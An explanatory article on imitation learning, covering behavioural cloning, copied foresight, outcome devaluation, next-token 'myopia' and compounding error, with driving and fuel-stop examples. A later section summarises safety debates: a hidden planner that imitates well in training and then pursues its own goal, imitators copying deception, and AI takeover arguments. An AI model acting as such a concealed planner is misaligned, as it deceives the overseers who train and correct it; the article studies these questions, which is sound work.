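# Far-sighted behaviour copied from demonstrators in imitation learning

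## Imitation learning, planning and horizon: the terms needed

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of a person or program that already has it. The person or program recorded is the *demonstrator*, and the trained system is the *imitator*. Much of the literature calls the demonstrator an "expert", but the method also works with a mediocre demonstrator, although the imitator will then be mediocre too.

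*Copied foresight* is far-sighted behaviour that an imitator shows because it fits a demonstrator's choices, whether or not it predicts any outcomes itself. For example, suppose a neural network is trained on hours of camera images to predict how a careful human driver moved the wheel and pedals at each moment. When it later drives on a country road, it brakes sixty metres before a bend hidden by a high hedge, though the road in view is empty. Braking there helps only later, and only on the rare day when something like a tractor is standing round the corner. The recordings contained no crashes, and the training procedure did not measure safety. The network brakes because it learned to copy the human driver, who slowed down at such places because of what might lie ahead.

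### States, policies and values

A *state* is a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a minimal set of variables which, together with the later control inputs, fixes the system's future regardless of how the system got there. Position, heading and speed may be enough for a car in town, but a racing car's state would also include variables for the tyres and suspension. A camera image is strictly an *observation*, from which the state has to be estimated. An *action* is whatever the actor does in a state, such as pressing the brake. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. A *reward* is a number that scores a single step. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and its *horizon* is the number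 of steps in it.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, supply a convenient notation. At each step $h$, from 1 to the horizon $H$, the actor finds itself in state $x_h$ and the policy $\pi$ yields an action $a_h$. A reward $r_h$ follows, and the next state depends, perhaps with some randomness, on the present state and action. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect over an episode:

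$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big]$$

The *action-value* is the reward still to come if the actor takes action $a$ in state $x$ at step $h$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q_h^{\pi}(x,a)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'} \,\Big|\, x_h=x,\ a_h=a\Big]$$

The symbol $\pi^\star$ denotes the demonstrator's policy. Foster and colleagues let it be any policy, not only an optimal one as the star might suggest.

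Far-sightedness appears in this notation as a difference between action-values. Suppose braking for the bend loses one second, a collision counts as a thousand seconds lost, and one bend in two hundred hides an obstacle that only a driver who has already slowed can avoid. Keeping speed then loses five seconds on average and braking loses one, so $Q$ is higher by four for braking, although its immediate reward is lower. The human driver may have come to prefer braking by reasoning, from an instructor's rule or after one bad fright, but the recording contains only a view of a hedge and a foot on the brake.

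### Behavioural cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*, which treats the task as ordinary supervised prediction. The algorithm is short:

1. Record the demonstrator and store the data as pairs of state and action.
2. Choose a model $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and adjust them to minimise the negative log-probability of the demonstrated actions.
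3. Run the resulting policy in the environment.

The loss in the second step, as *LM-GRASP* (2026) and many others write it, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded pairs. If the driver braked and the model had given braking a probability of 0.9, that pair contributes about 0.1 to the average; had the model said 0.1, the pair would contribute 2.3. Other losses are possible, such as the squared error of a steering angle, and they share the feature that matters here. A wrong prediction at the blind bend counts exactly as much as an equally wrong one on an empty straight, because neither $J$ nor $Q$ occurs anywhere in the formula.

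This kind of training is *consequence-blind*, meaning that the effects of the learner's output cannot change its loss, because the data are fixed in advance. In *on-policy training*, by contrast, the learner trains on situations that its own behaviour produces. A cloned policy encounters such situations only in the third step, after training, and they may differ from the recorded ones. This difference, called *distribution shift*, can lead to *compounding error*, where one mistake puts the policy in situations where further mistakes are more likely. It also exposes *causal confusion*, where the policy relies on something that accompanied the demonstrator's action without causing it.

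The method is older than its name. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces it to Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith's "Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems", published in a symposium volume in 1964. Surveys give later dates. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) places the foundations in the late 1980s, and *Imitation Learning* (2021) places the first formal definition in 1999. The best-known early system is ALVINN, a road-following network built at Carnegie Mellon University. Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) reports that it steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through woods on the campus at half a metre per second.

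That first network had no human driver to copy. It was trained on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with a geometrically calculated steering curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. Pomerleau later used a human demonstrator in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, training the network while a person drove at about four miles an hour, with the camera image as input and the person's steering as the target. After five minutes of training, the van could drive itself at up to twenty miles an hour, including on stretches of road that the training run had not covered. Demonstrations are still widely used in robotics. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) lists them alongside simulation and feedback from real runs as the experience from which robots learn physical behaviour.

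### Language-model pretraining as cloning

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *pretraining*, the long first phase of its education, consists of predicting each token of a huge body of text from the tokens before it. *PRISE* (2024), a paper on robot control, calls this a special case of behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The mathematics bears this out. As *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) sets out, such a model gets the probability of a whole text by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the text so far:

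$$p_\theta(w_1,\dots,w_T)=p_\theta(w_1)\cdot p_\theta(w_2\mid w_1)\cdots p_\theta(w_T\mid w_1,\dots,w_{T-1})$$

Here $w_1$ is the first token and $w_T$ the last. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token, and each term is the cloning loss for one state-action pair. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) minimises a sum of this kind, which it calls behavioural cloning, when it fine-tunes a language model on answers written by another model.

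During training, the model always receives the author's true earlier tokens, whatever it would have produced itself. This is called *teacher forcing*. Suppose the sentence is "The driver braked before the bend", and the model gives "accelerated" the highest probability as the third word. It incurs a loss for that, but still predicts the fourth word from "The driver braked". The term was in use by the end of the 1980s, when *The 'Moving Targets' Training Algorithm* mentioned it in a discussion of methods for training networks on sequences. Teacher forcing is practical because the true text is known in full, so a modern network can learn from every position at once. In use, the model generates one token at a time and predicts each from its own earlier output. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) gives the usual name for this mismatch between training and use, exposure bias.

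Text is an easier case than driving in one respect, though the analogy between them is otherwise loose. The next state of a text is just the old text with one token added, while a robot, as *PRISE* points out, has an internal state with its own dynamics.

A body of training text has millions of authors, who differ in ability and in what they were trying to do. We can formally treat them as a single demonstrator with a random policy $\pi^\star$, which gives each possible next token the probability that a text with the same beginning continues with that token. This demonstrator's competence varies with the context, so it might play chess like a grandmaster in one document and like a beginner in another. An imitator that fits it well has to use the context to narrow down who might be writing.

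The texts also have no task in common. Foster and colleagues judge an imitator by $J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)$, the reward the learned policy $\hat\pi$ loses relative to the demonstrator. The learner never observes this reward, but for driving it is at least clear what the reward would be. A recipe, a love letter and a lawsuit have no common score, so a low prediction loss implies nothing definite about $J$ until someone specifies a task.

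The term "action" also needs defining, because recordings differ in how much of the demonstrator's behaviour they include. A recording from inside a car includes every use of the brake. Text more often records results, so a company's annual report mentions the factory the company built but not the four sites it rejected. Text can also lose the order of events. A crime novelist may choose the murderer first and write the opening chapter last, but a language model has to predict the opening chapter first. The model clones the sequence of tokens in the finished text, which may not match the sequence of the author's decisions.

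### Planning, reinforcement learning and copying

An exercise from Gammelli and colleagues makes it easy to compare the routes to far-sighted behaviour. A shop sells one product, has room for five items, and decides each day how many to order. Each sale brings in 1.2, and rent is 1 a day. Storage costs 0.05 per item per night, and an order of $u$ items costs $\sqrt{u}$, so larger orders cost less per item. Between zero and four customers come each day, 1.9 on average.

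When the shelf is empty, ordering three gives the highest expected profit for that day, and ordering five gives about 0.38 less. But these figures imply that, after rent, a shop that orders three whenever it runs out loses roughly 0.09 a day in the long run, while one that orders five makes roughly 0.15. The larger order is an investment, and a shop can come to make it in more than one way.

*Planning* means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the outcomes of the alternatives. It requires a *world model*, a learned or given predictor of what follows from an action. Here the world model consists of the rule $f$ for the next day's stock and the probabilities of demand $d$. The exercise uses them in a procedure called value iteration, which recomputes a table of action-values over and over:

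$$Q_{k+1}(x,u)=\mathbb{E}_{d}\Big[R(x,u,d)+\gamma\max_{u'}Q_k\big(f(x,u,d),u'\big)\Big]$$

$R$ is the day's profit, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that sets the weight of later profits. If the table starts at zero, the first pass includes only today's profit and gives an order of three items. Each further pass adds another day, and with it the savings from a large order.

*Reinforcement learning* can work without the world model because it learns from rewards, including those that arrive long after the action that earned them. The shop has three years of records of stock, orders and profits. Using these records, an algorithm called Q-learning moves its estimate for each combination of stock and order towards the profit received plus the highest current estimate for the stock that followed. Later profits gradually raise the estimates of the orders that made them possible. The finished policy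 uses a table of these estimates to choose the order with the highest estimate for the current stock. Its choices take future profits into account, though it makes no predictions when it acts.

Now suppose that a new clerk inherits the owner's order book with the profit column torn out. The clerk notices that the owner always ordered five when the shelf was empty, does the same, and earns the shop the same 0.15 a day without knowing anything about demand or profit. Copying the owner's choices in this way is cloning, and it works equally well whether the owner had planned or had learned from experience. If large orders suddenly became expensive, a planner could recompute with the new cost and a reinforcement learner could adjust as new profits came in, but the clerk would go on ordering five until the owner's book showed something else. *LM-GRASP* has the same structure. Its demonstrator is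 a local search program that improves the order in which a set of jobs should run, and its imitator is a language model that learns to name the next job, given the jobs already placed. The model is trained on the orderings that came out best when the program compared alternatives.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same demonstrations to infer a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's choices, then finds a policy that scores well on it. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a clone of a city driver learns to turn right at a particular junction, whereas inverse reinforcement learning might learn that the driver prefers fast roads with few stop signs. It could then choose sensible routes through streets the driver never visited.

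### The length of a task and the reach of the actor

The horizon $H$ is a property of the task and is distinct from how far ahead the actor looks. A chess puzzle that requires a single move has a horizon of one, though the solver may have to work out six moves ahead to find it. A thermostat can run for a year without predicting anything about the next minute. For imitators, *look-ahead* means internal computation that represents future steps and uses them to choose the present one.

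ALVINN's 400-metre drive lasted more than thirteen minutes, but every steering target in its training data referred to a point only seven metres in front of the van. That distance helped define the target, and a network can match such a target by converting the position of the road's edges into a steering curve, without representing where the van will be later. Nothing in ALVINN's training depended on where a road led, and this limit showed at forks. Pomerleau reported that the network might produce two widely different directions at a fork, one for each branch, and that its output often swung back and forth between them.

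## How far-sighted choices enter a policy that predicts one action at a time

ALVINN's steering targets reached seven metres ahead of the van. A human driver's choices may depend on things hundreds of kilometres away, but cloning copies them the same way, one action at a time. We can see why this works, and where it stops working, by finding the policy that minimises the cloning loss.

### What the cloning loss fits

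Take a single state $x$, in which the demonstrator chooses each action $a$ with probability $\pi^\star(a\mid x)$. If the model's probabilities are $\pi(a\mid x)$, its average loss in that state splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a \pi^\star(a\mid x)\log \pi(a\mid x)=\underbrace{-\sum_a \pi^\star(a\mid x)\log \pi^\star(a\mid x)}_{\text{the demonstrator's own randomness}}+\underbrace{\sum_a \pi^\star(a\mid x)\log\frac{\pi^\star(a\mid x)}{\pi(a\mid x)}}_{\text{misfit}}$$

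The model cannot change the demonstrator's randomness, so it can lower its loss only by reducing the misfit, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the demonstrator's. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the demonstrator's action distribution. Suppose 80 per cent of recorded drivers brake at a certain kind of bend. A model that gives braking a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of about 0.50, while one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of about 0.93. The more confident model scores worse even if braking is the better choice at every such bend, because the loss measures agreement with the drivers, including the careless ones.

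Cloning averages this quantity over the recorded states, so states that the demonstrator never visits carry no weight. A flexible enough model with enough data will match the demonstrator in the states the demonstrator does visit. Other losses have different minimisers. For example, the average angle minimises squared error on the steering angle, so if half the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the model may learn to steer towards the tree.

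Now let the demonstrator be a planner who always takes the action with the highest action-value:

$$a^\star(x)=\arg\max_a Q(x,a)$$

$Q$ already accounts for all the later rewards. The imitator receives $a^\star(x)$ and learns to give it a probability close to one, but it never receives $Q$, the rewards or the environment's dynamics. Any other table of values that ranks the same action highest in each state would have produced the same recordings.

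A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more. A common model of imperfect choice makes the probability of an action proportional to $\exp(Q(x,a)/\tau)$, where a larger $\tau$ means a more careless demonstrator. It follows that

$$\log\pi^\star(a\mid x)-\log\pi^\star(b\mid x)=\frac{Q(x,a)-Q(x,b)}{\tau}$$

An imitator that fits these probabilities learns the differences in value up to a scale factor. But it learns the values that held when the demonstrations were recorded, and fitting the probabilities gives it no way to recompute those values.

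The same one-step fit also carries over to whole episodes. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of an episode under a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(x_1,a_1,\dots,x_H,a_H)=P(x_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h\mid x_h)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P(x_{h+1}\mid x_h,a_h)$$

The terms marked $P$ belong to the environment and are the same for the demonstrator and the imitator. They cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, which leaves

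$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}\,\|\,\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\big)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}^{\pi^\star}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^\star(\cdot\mid x_h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x_h)\big)\Big]$$

On the left is the misfit between two distributions over entire episodes, and on the right is the sum of the one-step misfits that cloning minimises. Foster and colleagues accordingly treat log-loss cloning as maximum-likelihood estimation of the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories. They prove that if a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies includes the demonstrator's, then after $n$ recorded episodes, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

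$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}\big)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for non-overlapping ones. With a thousand candidates, two thousand episodes and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 0.01. Episode length does not appear in the bound, although a policy with a separate rule for every step would need a much larger set of candidates. Even a small mismatch can reduce reward through compounding error.

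A model trained to predict one action at a time can still reproduce links between earlier and later choices. For example, a commuter might take an umbrella on 30 per cent of mornings, and walk home on 90 per cent of the days when she has it and 40 per cent of the days when she does not. A model that matches each choice separately will take the umbrella and walk home on 27 per cent of days, as she does, provided its evening input shows whether the umbrella is there. Without that information, the best it can do is walk home on 55 per cent of all days, and the combination falls to 16.5 per cent. A language model's input is the text so far, so a clue from chapter two can influence chapter nineteen as long as both fit in the model's context window.

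### The last station before an empty stretch

A driver with enough fuel for 200 km reaches the last station before a 300 km stretch without any. Stopping costs ten minutes and running dry costs 300. If each lost minute counts as a reward of minus one, then

$$Q(\text{stop})=-10,\qquad Q(\text{drive on})=-300$$

Every recorded driver stops at the station, so an imitator trained on the recordings stops too. It then crosses the empty stretch without trouble and looks prudent. But the recordings don't show that stopping saves 290 minutes. They would look the same if running out of fuel caused a delay of eleven minutes, or if the drivers had stopped for free coffee.

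Then a bridge closes, and the detour makes the empty stretch 600 km long, but a full tank lasts only 500 km. A planner that recalculates with the new distance finds that filling the tank now loses 310 minutes, ten for the stop and 300 for running out of fuel, which is worse than not stopping. It therefore considers other actions, such as also filling a spare can with fuel for another 200 km, which takes five more minutes and reduces the total loss to 15 minutes. If the shop has no cans, the planner can take another road that has petrol stations, provided that road is less than five hours slower. An imitator that has learned only "fill up here" still fills the tank and runs out of fuel 100 km before the next pump.

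The old recordings fit that rule and others. The imitator might have learned to stop whenever the gauge is below half, or to carry enough fuel for the distance on the road sign. In the recordings the gauge always showed 200 km and the sign always showed 300 km, so these rules all have the same loss. Only the rule about the sign would lead the imitator to take a can. The rule it learns depends on the network's design, how its training goes and the other data it has seen.

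### Testing for habit with outcome devaluation

Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to resolve a similar ambiguity in animals. The experimenter changes the value of an action's outcome and observes whether the action changes too. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in a control group. When the rats could press the lever again but received no food, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

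The lever must deliver no food during the test. Otherwise, a rat could learn to stop pressing by receiving the food it now dislikes. If the rat presses less without receiving the food, it must already have connected pressing with that particular food. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, calls pressing goal-directed when it depends on the food's current value. After enough training, some rats keep pressing out of habit for a pellet they would refuse to eat.

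Repetition alone does not decide when a habit forms. According to Bouton, rats that can press at any time may form one after about 360 rewarded responses, but rats in his laboratory that could earn food only during a thirty-second tone were still goal-directed after more than a thousand. Rats trained with the tone did form habits when every tone brought a reward, but not when only half did. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once its reward is predictable. A human demonstrator may also be acting from habit. Someone who has filled up at the same station every Friday for ten years may no longer think about the empty road beyond it and might fail the test in the first week of the detour, yet a recording of that stop would look just like a planner's.

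A strict devaluation test for the imitator would keep the road the same and make a full tank worthless. Suppose a van follows the car and supplies free petrol. A planner would drive past the station and save ten minutes, while an imitator with the rule "fill up here" would still stop. Keeping the network's parameters fixed during the test serves the same purpose as switching off the food supply. The detour is a different manipulation because it changes only the effect of filling up, and arriving matters as much as before.

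This difference is important because some actors can respond to new rewards without planning. One method of reinforcement learning stores a *successor representation*, a table $M(x,x')$ of how often an actor that starts in state $x$ can expect to visit each later state $x'$. Multiplying these visits by the current rewards gives the value of a state directly:

$$V(x)=\sum_{x'}M(x,x')\,R(x')$$

With the van behind the car, the reward for running dry rises from −300 to about zero, so the table immediately ranks driving on first. After the detour, however, the stored visits still imply that a full tank gets the car across. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that the early devaluation experiments changed only rewards, so a successor representation could explain their results as well as planning could.

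Failing the test is also ambiguous. According to Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, sensitivity to devaluation can confirm goal-directed control, but there is no comparable established criterion for positively detecting a habit. They also look for evidence that a particular cue controls a particular response. For the imitator, one could put the station's sign and canopy on an empty barn and see whether the car pulls in. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. The imitator may, for example, be bad at reading road signs.

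Neural networks also make a pass harder to interpret, because they may have learned from varied examples how the action depends on the consequence. Suppose the recordings cover two hundred stations, with empty stretches from 40 to 900 km, and the drivers took fuel cans when they needed them. A network can then reach a low loss only if its choice depends on the distance. It will handle the 600 km detour, but it may do so by comparing range with distance, or by applying a fitted boundary between "can" and "no can" without representing an empty tank. A better test would use a change absent from the recordings, such as a headwind that doubles fuel consumption.

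Even that would not completely separate copying from foresight, because an imitator can copy a way of finding things out. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) describes agents trained by imitation on expert data that could infer and use causal links never present in that data. They had learned to experiment before pursuing a goal, so they had to be able to intervene in their environment at test time. Similarly, a policy cloned from drivers who always check their consumption over the first fifty kilometres might cope with a headwind that none of those drivers ever met.

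A further complication with language models is that a model given the detour in its prompt will probably recommend a spare can because people have written plenty of advice about crossing deserts. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, examine this problem in 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. None of the studies ruled out extrapolation from the training text. Schulz and Scheuber propose asking at least two language models from other developers to forecast the response before anyone interprets it. If the forecasts get the direction and size of a change right, the experiment cannot distinguish the supposed inner state from a continuation of familiar text. They tried this on an experiment in which GPT-4's anxiety scores rose after stories of trauma and fell after relaxation texts.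 Three outside models predicted both changes, and the spare can would surely be as easy to forecast.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea behind devaluation to define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse starts between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, so the mouse finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it goes right and 30 per cent if it goes left. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it goes left.

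A trained policy with fixed parameters generally fails this definition because it does not adapt to such changes. Kenton and colleagues therefore count reinforcement learning as an agent when they include the training process, since retraining in a changed world would yield a different policy. In cloning, the demonstrator is the agent under this definition. Retraining the imitator on the old recordings would not change its policy, however long the detour. It would start taking cans only after human drivers had started taking them and been recorded doing so.

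### Three senses of short-sightedness

People often describe next-token prediction in language models as short-sighted, or "myopic". *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates three meanings of the word: not thinking about the future, not valuing it, and being blind to the consequences of one's own output. It argues that pretraining is short-sighted only in the third sense.

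Forecasting later events can improve a model's next prediction, so pretraining does not discourage it. For example, to predict a strong chess player's move, it helps to work out how the opponent would answer. Similarly, after "The maharajah arrived on", a model can choose better between "a" and "an" if it has some idea whether "horse" or "elephant" is coming. There is some evidence that both chess networks and language models look ahead, but how far they do so is an empirical question.

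"Valuing" the future here means that training gives weight to predictions beyond the next one. The loss for each token concerns only that token, but in a transformer, the design behind most language models, the calculation at each position can use intermediate results from earlier positions. Training that improves a later prediction therefore also adjusts the earlier calculations that fed into it. If capacity is limited, the network may give up some accuracy on one token to prepare for later ones. For example, the post cites evidence that models retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as its name appears, even though the next word is probably "is".

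The post also describes an attempt to remove this effect. The experimenters trained four ordinary transformers and four in which later losses could not adjust earlier calculations, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The restriction reduced performance only slightly in the smallest models and more in larger ones. The post gives no figures and calls the experiments preliminary, so they are weak evidence.

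A reader's comment beneath *How LLMs are and are not myopic* contains a small model that shows how training can give weight to later predictions and still be consequence-blind. A network has to predict $z_1$ from $x$, and then $z_2$ from $x$ and the true $z_1$. It has a shared component $f$ and a separate output component for each prediction:

$$y=f(x),\qquad \hat z_1=g_1(y),\qquad \hat z_2=g_2(y,z_1)$$

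Training adjusts $f$ to improve both predictions, so $f$ may lose some accuracy on $z_1$ to improve accuracy on $z_2$. Suppose that, in the data, $z_2$ is always 0 when $z_1$ is 0 but very hard to predict when $z_1$ is 1. Answering 0 more often for $z_1$ would help a system that could influence its own future, but it gains nothing here because $g_2$ always receives the true $z_1$ during training. Teacher forcing has the same effect in pretraining.

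Consequence-blind training gives a network no incentive to steer events towards outcomes that are easier to predict, but it does not limit what behaviour the network can reproduce. Human writing contains plenty of scheming and ambition, and a network that predicts people well will sometimes have to predict those too.

Text written by models weakens even this form of short-sightedness, because the training data may then depend on how the model behaves. Suppose one version of a model gives "stop for fuel" a probability $p_t$, and the next version trains on a mixture in which a share $\lambda$ of the text comes from the earlier version and the rest from humans, who write it with probability $p_{\text{human}}$. A perfect fit gives

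$$p_{t+1}=\lambda p_t+(1-\lambda)p_{\text{human}}$$

As long as some human text remains in each round, repeated rounds move the model back towards the human frequency. When none remains ($\lambda=1$), every value of $p$ reproduces itself, and the data no longer determine a correct answer. If people mostly republish outputs that worked well, the outputs' consequences also affect which text enters the data. The data are fixed within a single training run but change over several generations of models. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* leaves open how this affects the training goal, in theory or in practice.

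### What copied foresight implies about aims

A training procedure that ignores consequences can still produce a network that calculates them, and theorists disagree about what such a network would be trying to achieve. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, holds that a system can reason about consequences only to match an action. Such an imitator might work out that the car will run out of fuel after 200 km, infer that a sensible driver would stop, and stop. If it were copying a driver who always forgets about fuel, it could make the same forecast and drive past the station. Hubinger expects such a system to have no incentive of its own to deceive anyone, however far ahead it reasons, because its objective covers only the action it outputs, not that action's effects.

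Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, objects that a system whose plans achieve specific distant effects must contain reasoning about distant effects somewhere. Other critics built on this objection, arguing that any copy good enough to do the demonstrator's useful planning will also reproduce the demonstrator's deceptions. Hubinger accepts that a copy of a deceiver would deceive, and proposes choosing a demonstrator who does not. The example of the forgetful driver partly supports him, because it shows that the same forecast can serve different aims. But at a station where every recorded driver stops, "do what the driver would do" and "avoid running dry" lead to identical outputs, so the cloning loss cannot favour either. Hubinger concedes that ordinary imitation training may well produce a system with some other aim that happened to match the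 training data.

David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that if human decisions come from planning, a flexible model with a preference for simple explanations should learn to approximate the planning process. The approximation is unlikely to be exact, so the model may plan for a different goal. In Krueger's example, the human plans over a limited time or with a bounded utility function, and the model learns to plan without that limit. Recordings of day trips, for instance, may not distinguish a driver who wants enough fuel for today from one who wants never to run out again. Both would stop at the same stations, but only the second would keep storing fuel at home after the trip.

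Krueger adds several reservations and says he is quite uncertain how much the problem matters. The human may know things about the context that the imitator does not, so the learned solution may look very different. The errors in the copy may be fairly harmless, and designers could restrict the model so that it cannot learn anything like planning.

Cohen and Hutter give the most direct reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They reconstruct Krueger's worry as the claim that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler description of behaviour than "achieve X as a human would". They answer that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that a model in which people behave like people in most situations and like perfect optimisers in a few would be oddly complicated. If a small correction to the model would explain the data better, they expect advanced training to find it.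 This argument is persuasive when the data are broad, since people constantly show the limits of their ambitions by going home, getting bored or retiring, but less so for a narrow set of recordings, such as the day trips, in which the driver's limits never affect the recorded behaviour.

Cohen and Hutter also argue that advanced imitators of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had. An imitator that did these things would be easy to tell from a human, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well.

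Much of the paper deals with stories in which some part of the network takes over the whole. In one, a network able to simulate human planning must contain a planning routine, which would discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that imitating humans requires only the ordinary, slightly lazy kind of planning. Besides, a routine can output a plan, such as how a simulated driver would obtain petrol, without carrying it out.

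In a different scenario, a hidden planner imitates well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal in use. Cohen and Hutter object that a planner whose usefulness ends with each prediction has little reason to model a world that continues afterwards. They add that its only contribution during training would be the trivial one of approving the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating, and they expect training to gradually remove it. These claims about what training favours still need to be tested experimentally. The positive argument also depends heavily on the imitator being good in situations unlike those in its data. A flawless record doesn't guarantee this, since the fuel-stop imitator had one until the bridge closed.

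*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. For this design, the paper proves an upper bound on how likely an event is with the imitator in charge if it would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. The bound holds even in an environment that never resets, and the requests for help quickly become rare. An ordinary clone can't ask for help and must always choose an action itself.

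The reassurance weakens further when developers optimise an imitator for reward. They often add a KL penalty, which grows as the new policy moves away from the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that this may restrain the policy less than hoped, even when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian that gives some weight to every explanation it has not excluded. If the imitator assigns a bizarre action a probability of one in a thousand, only because its data have not ruled it out, then taking that action with certainty incurs a penalty of $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$, which a large enough reward will outweigh. At one in a trillion, the penalty would be 27.6. The paper recommends using a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives such actions less probability, and letting the optimised policy refuse to act when necessary.

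## How small errors take an imitator outside its demonstrations

The fuel-stop imitator failed because a bridge closed, but an imitator can also fail in an unchanged environment, through compounding error. If a cloned driver drifts towards the verge, its camera shows the road at an angle that is rare in a careful driver's recordings, so its next steering command is more likely to be wrong too.

### The classic argument

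Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010, and Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal version of their argument. Suppose that an imitator in familiar surroundings picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, that every step off course costs one unit of reward, and that the imitator never finds its way back. To make its first error at step $t$, it must act correctly $t-1$ times and then slip, which has probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. The slip ruins that step and all the later ones, $H-t+1$ in total. The expected loss is therefore

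$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)=H-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, an imitator that never recovers from a slip loses about 0.53 steps on average in a 10-step task and 37 in a 100-step task, so a task ten times as long leads to a loss about seventy times as large. An imitator that recovered immediately would lose only the steps on which it slipped, an average of 0.1 in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one. The loss without recovery is roughly $\varepsilon H^2/2$ as long as $\varepsilon H$ is small. In longer tasks it approaches $H$, because the imitator slips early in nearly every episode.

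Ross and Bagnell's theorem is more general. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and a policy disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's states, the policy loses at most $H^2\varepsilon$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this quadratic growth can occur. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and errs 1 per cent of the time when given the correct previous item. When it uses its own previous outputs instead, it can make about 29 mistakes in 100 items. The same figure results if the answers are yes or no and each slip reverses all later answers until the next slip reverses them back.

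### What a good demonstrator never shows

The assumption that the imitator never recovers is more reasonable than it sounds, because a cloned policy can learn a correction only from recordings that contain one. Human drivers correct small errors all the time, but a competent demonstrator seldom needs to make a large correction. A far-sighted demonstrator needs even fewer, because foresight is largely a matter of acting before trouble starts. For example, drivers who always fill up before a long stretch without fuel stations never show what they would do if they ran out halfway across. The demonstrations therefore contain the least information about situations that require planning a recovery.

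Ross and colleagues found that small errors led to this problem in two video games. In *Super Tux Kart*, a human player steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a simple linear controller learned to predict the steering from the image. The controller kept driving the kart off the track. Recording more laps did not help, because most of the laps were very similar and none included recoveries from the kinds of mistakes the controller made.

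The demonstrator in *Super Mario Bros.* was a near-optimal planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact result of each action. With this foresight, it always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings contained no example of a jump from right up against one. Without such an example, the cloned controller sometimes left Mario stuck against an obstacle, a position from which the planner could easily have freed him. Performance again stagnated as the data grew.

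### Asking the demonstrator about the imitator's mistakes

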